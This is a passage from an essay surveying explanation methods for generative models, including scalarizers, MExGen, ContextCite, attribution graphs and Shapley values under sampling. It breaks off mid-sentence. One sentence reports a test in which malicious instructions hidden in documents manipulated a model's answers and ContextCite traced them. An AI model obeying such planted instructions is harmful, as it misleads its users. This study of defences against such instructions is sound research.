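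They tested this further in a simulation with one reliable feature, one shortcut and many irrelevant features. A simple generative classifier gave almost no weight to the shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. When the reliable feature was noisier, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression. The objective thus changed what each classifier relied on, but the same kind of explanation, the feature weights, showed this for both.

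The most direct claim that generative classifiers are easier to explain comes from Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*. Their model represents an image as a series of tokens, from coarse to fine, and computes how probable each one is under a given label. They score a token by

log [ p(token | earlier tokens, label) / p(token | earlier tokens) ],

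which is positive when the label makes the token more probable. Subtracting the scores for "goose" from those for "little blue heron" shows which parts of a photograph favour the heron. A purely discriminative classifier does not compute these probabilities, so generative training does provide new material for an explanation.

Chen and colleagues compared these scores with LIME and SHAP on their own classifier. The deletion test is a version of erasure that tracks the probability of the correct label, so a lower result is better. The insertion test works in reverse, adding the highest-scoring parts of an image first, so a higher result is better. They ran both tests before and after further training that strengthened the link between images and labels:

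| Method | Insertion, before | Deletion, before | Insertion, after | Deletion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.979 | 0.192 | 0.939 | 0.614 |
| SHAP | 0.853 | 0.432 | 0.902 | 0.746 |
| Token scores | 0.845 | 0.346 | 0.944 | 0.605 |

LIME was clearly best before the further training, but the token scores were slightly ahead of it afterwards. Chen and colleagues conclude that the further training improved explainability, but the deletion result for their own method got worse. The experiment shows that two older methods work on a generative model when its output is a label. It cannot show that generative classifiers are easier to explain, because Chen and colleagues tested no discriminative classifier in this way.

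Other researchers build classifiers to be understandable from the start. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) presents one such classifier, a hybrid of generative and discriminative methods for data with missing values. We can learn little from such designs about large neural networks, whose parameters are unreadable whether the training objective is generative or discriminative.

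### Four meanings of "generative"

The word can refer to a model's training objective, its architecture, the form of its output or the way people use it. The hard cases combine these differently:

| System | Training objective | Architecture | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes spam filter | Model words and labels jointly | Sum of word scores | One label | Sorting email |
| Language model, yes or no | Predict the next token | Language model | One of two answers | Sorting email |
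| Language model, letter | Predict the next token | Language model | Long text | Writing |
| Diffusion classifier | Remove noise from images | Image generator | One label | Naming a breed |
| Grathwohl and colleagues' network | Model images and labels | Image classifier | Label or image | Either |
| Translation system | Predict a translation from its original | Text-to-text network | Text | Translating |
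| Image generator, no prompt | Remove noise from images | Image generator | Image | Creating pictures |

The training objective affects what a true explanation will contain, as the toxic-comment classifiers suggest. It also matters when researchers trace an output to training examples with influence functions, which use the quantity that training minimised. But neither effect creates a new kind of question. For example, people can ask which words made a comment look toxic regardless of how the classifier was trained.

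Architecture matters to explanation methods that use a model's internals, but it does not separate generative models from other models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods for language models by three architectures: encoder-only models, which mainly analyse text; decoder-only models, which continue it; and encoder-decoder models, which turn one text into another. It lists feature attribution under all three. One study it cites applies LIME to an encoder-only fake-news detector, and another applies a version of SHAP to an encoder-decoder model that answers questions from documents.

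The form of the output is a better basis for the line between generative and discriminative, because it determines what there is to explain. Unlike a label, a generated letter has to be converted to a number before it can be explained. This requires a function called a scalarizer, and someone has to choose which of the letter's properties it scores.

The line also depends on how the system is used, which determines whether it samples its answer or takes the most probable one, whether there is a prompt to examine, and what the person receiving the output wants to know. For example, someone using a model to sort email may ask why it answered "yes", while someone sending a letter it wrote may ask where a sentence came from.

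A framework for models that are generative in Ng and Jordan's sense would therefore cover naive Bayes, which needs no new framework, and could leave out translation systems, whose outputs resemble a chatbot's. The argument for a separate framework is more plausible if it is about open-ended outputs and how people use them. The framework would then have to include some formally discriminative systems and exclude language models that answer only yes or no.

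### The precedent of unsupervised models

XAI researchers have faced a similar problem with unsupervised models, which find patterns in unlabeled data and so have no "cat" score to explain. For instance, clustering algorithms sort data into unnamed groups, and anomaly detectors pick out unusual cases.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, studied a detector that compares each new input with stored examples of normal data. Its score falls towards zero as an input becomes less similar to them, so it measures strangeness poorly and barely distinguishes an odd input from an extremely odd one. With one stored example and a standard bell-curve measure of similarity, inputs at distances of 3 and 6 score about 0.01 and 0.00000002. The negative logarithm of the score keeps growing with distance, and is 4.5 and 18 for the same inputs. They chose to explain this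 quantity, rewrote the detector as a small neural network that computes it, and traced the result back to the input.

They also argued that normal and anomalous cases need different explanations. Similar stored examples best explain why an input counts as normal, while the input's own features best explain why it counts as an anomaly. The new task raised a new question about explanation, and the researchers answered it with methods they already had.

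Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, did the same for k-means, an algorithm that assigns each data point to the nearest of several cluster centres. Suppose a shop groups its customers by visits per month and items per visit. Cluster A has its centre at (1, 2) and cluster B at (5, 3). A customer at (2, 2) has a squared distance of 1 from A and 10 from B, so A wins by 9. Visits account for 8 of that margin and items for 1. In general, the margin of cluster c over a rival k is

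‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μₖ)·x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²,

where μ_c and μₖ are the two centres. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which one layer of a neural network can compute. A second layer takes a smoothed minimum of the margins over all rivals. The network gives exactly the same assignments as the original algorithm and requires no retraining, so existing techniques can trace its output back to the features. Montavon (2020), in *XAI Beyond Classifiers*, presented this conversion as a general approach to unsupervised models, although the work on clustering left other families of algorithms for later.

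Many unsupervised networks produce something less convenient than a cluster, namely a long list of numbers that represents the input and has no obvious meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, apply attribution to these lists by wrapping the network f in a function that returns one number:

gₓ(x̃) = f(x)·f(x̃).

Here x is the original input and x̃ is an altered copy. The function g multiplies the lists f(x) and f(x̃) entry by entry and adds up the results. If f(x) is (3, 0, 1), the original scores 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. If hiding a feature changes the list to (1, 2, 1), the score drops to 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, which suggests that the feature mattered. SHAP and similar methods can then explain g as they would any classifier score. For language models, a function like g is called a scalarizer.

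This wrapper discards information. The second entry in the example rose from 0 to 2, but the score would still be 4 if it had risen to 200, because the original entry was zero. Tracing representations to training examples also requires researchers to choose which parameters an explanation should cover, because some networks learn to compress an input and then reconstruct it. Users often keep only the part that compresses, but the training error depends on both parts. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore call the extension to models without labels "non-trivial", even though the wrapper is simple.

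Extending XAI in this way had practical value. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) used specially developed explanation techniques to show that unsupervised models are often right for the wrong reasons. The Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organisation, announced a book in which researchers from the same circle extend the approach further. According to the announcement, techniques for explaining classifications can also help with generative models.

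The precedent supports the mixed view over a separate framework. Researchers overcame the absence of labels, which had seemed like a fundamental obstacle, by rethinking what to explain. Once they had chosen a suitable quantity, they could apply familiar methods to it.

The analogy with generated text is weakest at that step. K-means already makes one decision about each data point, and the equivalent network preserves it exactly, whereas a scalarizer reduces a letter to a number that many different letters can share. A trained clustering algorithm of this kind also gives the same answer every time, and its input contains everything that distinguishes one case from another, while a generated letter may depend on chance and on knowledge missing from a short prompt. Users of an anomaly detector agree that they want to know what makes a case unusual, but readers of the same letter may want different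 things explained, such as its tone, its facts or what it left out.

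## Explaining an output with many parts

The most obvious difference between a classifier's label and a generated letter is size, which Schneider measures in bits. A yes-or-no classifier produces one bit, and a classifier that chooses among millions of labels produces a few dozen at most. Generated texts and pictures usually contain thousands to millions of bits. On this basis, Schneider contrasts a label, which is a single decision, with an output that involves many decisions.

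### Does size separate the two kinds?

Image segmentation is a useful test case, because it is a discriminative task with a very large output. Suppose a network assigns each pixel of a photograph to one of 21 classes, such as "dog" or "road". If the photograph measures 512 by 512 pixels, the finished map can carry up to

512 × 512 × log₂ 21 ≈ 262,144 × 4.39 ≈ 1.15 million bits.

A chatbot's answer of 500 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry at most 500 × log₂ 50,000, or about 7,800 bits. The maximum for the segmentation map is nearly 150 times larger. If output size were the reason for a separate framework, the case for one would be stronger for segmentation than for chatbots.

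These figures are upper limits. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same class, and most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, so real maps and answers contain far less information. Even with this correction, output size does not cleanly separate the two kinds of system. Size is also distinct from how much an output can vary by chance once the input is known.

Segmentation maps are easier to compare than letters because their designers fixed the list of classes in advance and every map has the same grid. To find out why the network labeled something a dog, a researcher can add up the "dog" scores in one region, alter the photograph, and add up the scores in the same region again. With a letter, the hard part is deciding what to compare. If the researcher removes a sentence from the prompt, the new letter may be shorter and make its points in a different order, and its tone isn't located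 in any particular word.

### Turning a property into a function

The extension view has a general answer to this problem. Let x be the prompt, Y the output and s a property of the output that someone can score. Then define

g(x) = E[s(Y) | x],

which is the average score over all the outputs that the model might produce from x. (If the system samples its outputs, estimating this average takes repeated runs.) The function g takes an input and returns one number, and methods such as LIME and SHAP need nothing more.

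Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer complaints. The prompt contains a request for a reply, the customer's remark that six weeks have passed without an answer, and an instruction to stay under 100 words. One property of the reply is whether it apologises. For this property, s is 1 if the reply apologises and 0 if it does not, so g is the probability of an apology. Another property is the reply's length.

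| Parts of the prompt present | Probability of an apology | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 200 |
| Six-week wait only | 0.7 | 240 |
| Word limit only | 0.1 | 80 |
| Both | 0.5 | 90 |

For the apology, the Shapley value of the wait is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 and that of the word limit is (0 − 0.2)/2 = −0.1. For the length, the values are 25 words for the wait and −135 words for the limit. The wait mainly explains why the bank apologised, and the limit mainly explains why the letter is short. Both explanations are correct, although they rank the parts of the prompt differently.

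Any single property leaves out most of the letter, but a researcher can use as many properties as necessary. If s is 1 for one particular text and 0 for every other text, then g is the probability of that text. Repeating this for every possible text recovers the model's entire distribution, which means the reduction loses nothing in principle. But nobody could read that many explanations, so someone has to select a few. Schneider's classification of explanation methods allows for selecting a few, since it separates explanations of a single attribute of an output from explanations of all its attributes.

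### MExGen, step by step

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* turns the reduction into a procedure called MExGen, which explains a model's summaries of a supplied text and its answers to questions about that text. The first step is to choose a scalarizer, a function that maps the output to a single number. The options depend on whether the user has access to the model's token probabilities or only to the text it generates.

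If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen scores an altered input x by how probable it makes the original output y°:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(y°ₜ | y°₁, …, y°ₜ₋₁, x),

where ℓ is the number of tokens in the original output and the sum runs over all of them. Each term is the log-probability of the next original token, given the altered input and the original tokens before it. Dividing by ℓ prevents long outputs from scoring low merely because they are long. When ℓ is 1, only log p(y°₁ | x) remains. If that one token is a label, this is the quantity that researchers already use to explain text classifiers. The formula thus treats a classifier's label as an output that happens to be one token long.

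Without those probabilities, MExGen compares the new output with the original. One scalarizer turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Another, BERTScore, makes a similar comparison between individual words in context. Others use a second model to estimate how probable the original is given the new text, or whether the original implies the new text.

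To handle long inputs, MExGen scores larger pieces first, such as paragraphs or sentences, and then splits only the most important ones into smaller pieces, such as phrases or words. For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, it could score the 40 sentences, split the top two into words, and then score 78 pieces in the second round (the 38 other sentences and 40 words). Going straight to words would mean scoring 800 pieces.

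MExGen then applies a version of LIME or SHAP that needs fewer runs of the model. Its version of SHAP, L-SHAP, considers only combinations of a piece with its near neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, 20 sentences require at most eight combinations each, or 160 in total, instead of more than a million. L-SHAP therefore misses any interaction between distant sentences. The version of LIME, C-LIME, limits the number of altered inputs to a multiple of the number of pieces, such as ten times as many, whereas standard LIME uses thousands. It also changes only a few pieces at once, so the altered inputs stay close to the original.

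To test the explanations, the team removed the highest-ranked parts of each input first and measured how much the score changed, stopping when a fifth of the tokens were gone. A larger area under the resulting curve means the parts ranked highest had more influence on the score. The team mainly compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software library. A simple leave-one-out method, which removes one piece at a time, served as a baseline within MExGen.

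| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSum news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

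C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP in every row, clearly for DistilBart and narrowly for the other models. L-SHAP did better than C-LIME in the third row, although the paper describes C-LIME as consistently the best method. Leave-one-out also beat PartitionSHAP on DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large, so part of MExGen's advantage there may come from dividing the text into natural pieces rather than from its more elaborate scoring. In all of these tests, the team graded each explanation with the same scalarizer that had produced it, so the results show only that the methods find the parts of the input that change that scalarizer's value.

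The team also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, who compared explanations of generated summaries in pairs. Significantly more of them judged C-LIME to be more faithful than L-SHAP, and they also preferred it. They had no significant preference between explanations that highlighted whole sentences and those that also highlighted phrases. The team acknowledges that such a survey measures how faithful an explanation seems, which may differ from how faithful it is. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) lets users decide how to divide the text. Participants in a user study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from PartitionSHAP and MExGen, though this does not show that the explanations were more faithful.

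### Tracing a statement to its sources

People often give a language model documents to work from and then want to know where a statement in its answer came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support the statement as a citation should, from contributive sources, which caused the model to write it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the misread sentence is a contributive source, but no source corroborates the false statement.

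ContextCite looks for contributive sources. It makes random versions of the documents, keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability, and calculates the probability p of the original answer given each version. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences were kept, and the weights are the explanation. It predicts log(p/(1 − p)) instead of p because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. To explain one statement instead of the whole answer, it uses the probability of that statement given the documents, the question and the part of the answer before it.

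In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 random versions of the text. Ordinarily, 32 measurements cannot determine 98 weights, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a fitting method that sets most weights to zero by penalising their total size. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both lowered the converted score by about the sum of their separate effects.

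The team tested the method on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 random versions, ContextCite matched or outperformed every alternative tested, including leave-one-out and a measure of similarity in meaning. It also accurately ranked the effects of removing random groups of sentences. When the team hid malicious instructions in the documents to manipulate the answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

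Wu and colleagues had doubted that methods of this type would suit large language models. Such methods imitate a complex model with a simple one, and few simple models can write text. They also need many runs of the complex model. ContextCite avoids the first problem because its simple model only has to predict a number, and it needs fewer runs because it assumes that few sentences matter. The ContextCite paper acknowledges that many of the method's main design choices come from earlier work on input features, training examples and model components.

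*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes this task as a special case of feature attribution and focuses on reducing the computation it requires. It starts from the leave-one-out score, the drop in the answer's log-probability when one source is removed. On a set of questions that require several documents, the score for removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the scores for its sentences. This supports scoring large pieces first, as MExGen also does. Small models gave scores similar to those of much larger models from the same family. *AttriBoT* combines such shortcuts with the reuse of earlier calculations to estimate leave-one-out scores more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy.

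Another way to save computation is to learn from past removals. Language models have many attention heads, components that each assign weights to earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. A simple average of these weights had worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore uses a weighted sum, learning how much each head should count by predicting the effects of removing text. Once trained, the method explains new answers without further removals. It was about as accurate as methods that remove text for every new answer and several times more efficient, but it requires access to the model's internals.

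### Edited pictures and missing tokens

The same reduction applies when the output is a picture. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* explains systems that edit a photograph according to a written instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". Its method, gSMILE, deletes different words from the instruction and runs the editor on the same photograph each time. A separate vision model turns each edited picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. gSMILE measures how far each list is from the one for the edit made with the full instruction, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much one distribution must be rearranged to obtain the other. Like LIME, it then fits a weighted sum that predicts this distance from which words are present.

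In one test, the thesis marked keywords in each instruction and checked whether they received higher scores than the other words. Across ten instructions, the chance that a keyword outranked another word was 0.89 for the editor Instruct-Pix2Pix, 0.84 for Img2Img-Turbo and 0.44 for Diffusers-Inpaint. Random scores would give 0.5. However, this test measures plausibility. If an editor ignores the keyword "snowing", a faithful explanation should give that word a low score and fail the test.

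The thesis also measures how well the weighted sum fits the distance, which is more informative about faithfulness. For the snow instruction, the weighted sum accounted for 72% of the variation in distance for Instruct-Pix2Pix and 62% for Img2Img-Turbo, but only 13% for Diffusers-Inpaint, so the word scores are a poor guide to how that editor behaved. Even with a good fit, the scores would not show which change a word caused, because the distance reflects any change in the picture's content. A word could score highly by darkening the sky without adding any snow.

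Deleting words also creates odd instructions, such as "Transform the to it", and an editor's response to these may reveal little about how it handles normal ones. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this problem for text by treating a token as unknown instead of deleting it. For the token at position μ in the prompt, their score is

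A_μ = log [ p(response | full prompt) / p(response | prompt with token μ unknown) ].

The denominator averages the response's probability over every token that could fill the gap, giving more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model responds "Paris" with probability 0.9. If the word "France" were missing, the model might fill the gap with "France" with probability 0.2 and spread the other 0.8 over alternatives, with which "Paris" has an average probability of 0.01. The denominator is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188, and the score for "France" is log(0.9/0.188), or about 1.6. A word that the response does not depend on scores close to zero.

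SHAP defines a missing feature in much the same way, but in practice it often assumes that features are independent, because a typical classifier has no information about which inputs go together. A language model learns which tokens are likely in a given context, so the older definition is easier to apply properly to generative models. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the exact calculation scores the response once for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the prompt.

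Shilpika and colleagues tried the score on eight small models and seven prompts, which is too few to show how well it works in general. In one case, it helped improve a muddled answer that a small Llama model gave to a question about a short text labelled "Passage". Part of that label received a negative score, which means that the response would have been more probable with other tokens in its place. The model's top alternative suggested the word "Sentence", and the answer became more coherent when the team used that label instead.

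### Whose property, and which scalarizer?

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* also tested how much the choice of scalarizer matters by comparing how different scalarizers ranked the parts of an input. On this measure, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings from BERTScore and from a scalarizer based on a summarisation model scored 0.75 for agreement when explaining summaries and 0.83 when explaining answers. The scalarizer that used the explained model's own probabilities gave clearly different rankings from all those that compared texts.

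The best scalarizer depends on the test. Explanations based on probabilities did well when the team graded them by probability and by two measures of textual similarity, so the team recommends probabilities where they are available. But the practitioners in the survey preferred explanations based on BERTScore and judged them more faithful. This may be because BERTScore tolerates rewording while probabilities, as Wu and colleagues pointed out, do not.

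People who explain classifiers face a milder version of this choice. They have to decide which label to explain, and whether to use its probability or its log-odds, the converted scale that ContextCite uses. In the earlier loan example, income accounts for 67% of the total change in probability and 65% of the total change in log-odds. The two shares are close because both scales measure how strongly the classifier favours the loan. The choice has far more influence on the explanation when the output is open-ended, because scalarizers for a letter can measure things as different as apology and length, and nobody can list all the options in advance.

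Scalarizers that rely on a second model also introduce a source of error. A classifier itself computes the score being explained, but when a separate model scores the tone of a generated letter, the explanation describes both models together. If the scoring model mistakes sarcasm for praise, even a faithful attribution will trace a mistake that the generator did not make. Researchers can check for such errors by comparing the scores with human judgements of the same letters. This comparison tests the scalarizer, while the attribution is still judged by its faithfulness.

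### Earlier output as a cause

In a language model, earlier parts of the output help cause later parts, which complicates attribution. The earlier two-token model began with "Bad" 40% of the time, and the probability of "news" was 0.9 after "Bad" and 0.3 after "Good". Suppose its prompt contains the sentence "The application failed". Deleting that sentence reduces the probability of "Bad" from 0.4 to 0.1 but doesn't change the probability of "news" after either first word.

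Suppose the model wrote "Bad news", and a user wants to know whether the sentence in the prompt led to the word "news". One method keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed, as ContextCite does when it explains a single statement, and compares the probability of "news" after "Bad" with and without the sentence. Both probabilities are 0.9, so the sentence gets a score of 0. A second method generates the first token again. The sentence raises the probability of "Bad" from 0.1 to 0.4, and "news" follows with probability 0.9 after "Bad" and 0.3 otherwise. The probability of ending in "news" is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54 with the sentence and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 without it, which gives the sentence a score of 0.18. The first method measures only the sentence's direct influence on "news", while the second also counts its influence through the word "Bad". The function g(x)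 takes the second approach because it averages over complete outputs.

Neither comparison shows the path the influence took. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, a method that does. CAGE first uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated token was influenced by every token before it. The scores form a table with one row per generated token. The first columns show the influence of the prompt, and the remaining columns show the influence of earlier output. CAGE then traces the influence of earlier output back to the prompt.

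For example, suppose the scores for each generated token are shares that add up to one. The first generated token's shares are 0.9 for prompt word A and 0.1 for prompt word B. The second token's shares are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for the first generated token. Dividing that 0.7 between A and B in the same proportions as the first token's shares gives A a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83, and B a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17. Counting only direct influence would give A just 0.2, which badly understates its role. The calculation assumes that influences multiply along a path and add up across paths, which may not hold in a neural network.

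The question "Did the second sentence lead to the fifth?" is new because the model produces its output in sequence. The question does not arise for a classifier that returns one label or a segmentation network that labels every pixel at once, since neither has earlier output that could affect later output. It does arise for translation systems that write one word at a time, even though they are discriminative in the formal sense.

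Existing methods can answer much of this new question, as the mixed view would predict. Researchers can treat the text generated so far as part of the input and score its sentences like any others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry do this to find which parts of a model's intermediate reasoning influenced its final answer. CAGE adds a rule for combining the scores, but that rule also has a precedent. Wu and colleagues describe older methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, that work back through a network's layers to break its prediction down into contributions from its inputs.

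### When there is no prompt

The reduction is least useful when an image generator runs without a prompt. With no x, the function g becomes a constant, such as the average brightness of all the pictures the system produces, and there are no parts of a prompt for an attribution method to divide that value among.

The same gap exists for classifiers, but it is easier to overlook. In the loan example, the classifier gave a score of 0.2 without the applicant's income or debt. Shapley values explain the rise from 0.2 to 0.8, but not why the score started at 0.2. The starting score depends partly on the training data, which may contain many refused loans. For a typical classifier, this unexplained base is a small part of what a user wants to know, but it grows as the input becomes less informative. For example, when a language model answers from knowledge it acquired in training, ContextCite should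 find that none of the supplied sentences matters, which is correct but leaves the user without a source.

Without a prompt, researchers can explain only the base. They can still choose a property of the output, but they have to attribute it to the network's components or, as the datamodels method does, to training examples.

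## Explaining an output produced partly by chance

A bank's language model may write two different letters in reply to the same complaint. Removing parts of the prompt and measuring the change in g(x), the average of a property over all the letters the model might write, can show why an apology is likely. But a customer whose letter contained no apology may want to know why that particular letter turned out as it did, and an average over all possible letters is not enough to answer that.

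An ordinary classifier always returns the same score for the same input, so one experiment answers both questions. Deleting the applicant's debt and running the classifier again shows what would have happened without the debt. With sampling, a second run can differ from the first because of the change to the prompt, the new draw, or both. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference between the two questions using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention changes something and measures what happens in general, while a counterfactual is about how a particular past event would have gone if something had been different.

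### Why a prompt tends to produce a property

Shapley values must add up exactly to the total change in the output, and randomness in the output can upset this sum. Suppose a language model writes the decision letter in the earlier loan example, and the four numbers are now the share of letters that approve the loan: 0.2 with neither feature in the prompt, 0.5 with income only, 0.3 with debt only and 0.8 with both. The Shapley values are still 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt, which add up to the total rise of 0.6.

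The calculation uses the share for income alone twice, adding it to work out what income contributes and subtracting it to work out what debt contributes after income. Suppose the software generates a new batch of letters each time, and the share is 0.5 in the first batch but 0.6 in the second. Debt now seems to add only 0.2 after income, so its average falls to (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. The two contributions then sum to 0.55, although the total rise is still 0.6.

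*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that this can happen with any number of features, because independent draws for the same combination do not cancel out. The paper's remedy is caching, or storing the first result for each combination and reusing it. If the software keeps the 0.5, the contributions again sum to 0.6. Caching also reduces the number of evaluations in an exact calculation with ten features from 10,240 to 1,024.

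However, caching corrects the sum but not the individual values. If the stored batch gave 0.6, income gets 0.45 and debt 0.15. These add up to 0.6, but both are wrong by 0.05. The same problem affects the rule that a feature with no effect should score zero. Naudot and colleagues show that their method obeys this rule whenever the measured results with and without the feature are equal. But two batches of letters will rarely give exactly equal results, even if the feature has no effect on the model's probabilities. Naudot and colleagues also warn that caching may make a system look less random than it is.

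Generating more letters makes the values more accurate. Naudot and colleagues point out that repeated sampling does not restore the exact sum. This is true for any finite number of letters, but the error shrinks predictably as the number grows. If the true share is p, the share in a batch of n letters has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In the loan example, redrawing the two middle values (income only and debt only) leaves a gap in the sum with a standard deviation of about 0.48/√n, which is 0.15 for batches of 10 letters, 0.05 for 100 and 0.015 for 1,000. As the batches grow, both draws for a combination approach the same true average, so the gap approaches zero. The Shapley rule therefore applies to these averages just as it does to a classifier's score, and chance makes the values harder to estimate without changing their meaning.

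Models other than generative ones also have random outputs. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) notes that many classifiers output a distribution over labels. SHAP usually explains one number taken from that distribution, such as the probability of "cat". The paper proposes explaining the distribution itself, by treating the label as a random draw and calculating how often adding a feature would change it from one label to another.

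In their simplest example, a classifier answers "yes" when it is given exactly one of two features, and "no" when it is given neither or both. Whichever feature is added first raises the probability of "yes" by 1, and whichever is added second lowers it by 1, so each has a Shapley value of zero even though it changes the answer every time it is added. The distributional value retains both effects by giving a probability of one half to a flip in each direction. Franceschi and colleagues prove that averaging the flips, counted as +1 and −1, always gives the ordinary Shapley value.

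To count flips, they use the same random numbers with and without the feature. Otherwise a feature that does nothing would seem to matter, because two independent draws will disagree half the time if the probability of "yes" is 0.5 in both cases.

The team used the same approach to study how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "She works as a" and "He works as a", limiting the model to about 100 possible answers. Changing the subject's sex changed the answer with a probability of 0.80 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.46 in the largest. In the small version, the most common change was from "pilot" for a man to "nurse" for a woman, with a probability of 0.29. The method, which was designed for any model with a probabilistic output, therefore works on both classifiers and language models, at least when the list of possible answers is short.

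### Counterfactual prompts

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, by Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, adapts counterfactual explanations to open-ended text. The paper identifies four challenges. First, a generated text is not a single decision that can flip, so the method uses a separate classifier to score each text for one characteristic, such as toxicity. Second, most counterfactual methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but word order matters in a prompt, so the user chooses which pieces to test, such as words, sentences or whole documents. Third, someone has to decide what replaces a missing piece. The experiments mostly use underscores, which signal to the model that something is hidden. Fourth, the same prompt can produce some texts with the characteristic and some without it.

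Only the last of these challenges comes from chance. A spam classifier may also depend on word order, and explaining its decisions also requires a substitute for missing words.

To deal with chance, the method generates several texts from each prompt and combines their scores into one, such as the average sentiment or the share of toxic texts. An explanation is a set of pieces of the prompt whose removal brings the combined score below a chosen threshold, when removing only some of them would not. The search algorithm, PCE-1, first checks that the original prompt's score exceeds the threshold. It then masks one piece at a time and generates a new batch of texts for each masked prompt. Any piece whose masking brings the score below the threshold counts as an explanation. The algorithm next tries combinations of the remaining pieces, starting with the smallest, and skips any that contain an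 explanation already found. In the experiments, it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

For example, Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2. Most of the stories had a negative tone, but some were positive. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, but many stories were still negative, so it would be wrong to say that removing the word turns a negative story into a positive one. If the user had wanted very negative stories to be rare, removing "horrible" might not have been enough, in which case the algorithm would have returned a different explanation or none. The explanation therefore depends on which feature of the distribution the user cares about.

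The paper's three case studies use two small language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In each case, the team also tested on OLMo whether the explanations were useful for choosing or rewriting prompts:

| Characteristic | Runs per prompt | Prompts compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news stories | 10 | New headlines rich in words from the explanations | 49.8% right-leaning |
| | | Random headlines | 38.3% |
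| | | The word-rich headlines with synonyms for those words | 31.4% |
| Toxic text | 100 | New prompts built from words in the explanations | 3.0% toxic |
| | | New prompts built from any words in the worst prompts | 2.3% |
| | | Original collection of prompts | 0.6% |
| Negative stories | 10 | Sentences from the explanations paraphrased | 0.28 average negativity |
| | | Random sentences paraphrased | 0.31 |
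| | | Original prompts | 0.39 |

The political results are the strongest. Both the difference from random headlines and the effect of synonyms were statistically significant. The headlines tested were also different from those that had produced the explanations, so the words had some general influence on the model. The other two comparisons are less convincing because the advantage over random words or sentences was small compared with the variation in the results.

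Individual explanations need more caution. Both models wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, but masking "to" reduced it to 1 of 10, and masking "Democrat", "accusation" or "challenges" had a similar effect. Perhaps masking almost any word in this headline disrupts the story. If so, the explanation reflects the effect of inserting underscores more than the importance of the words they replace.

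Ten runs are also too few to detect modest effects. Suppose that masking a word changes the probability of a property from 0.5 to 0.6. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each prompt is approximately

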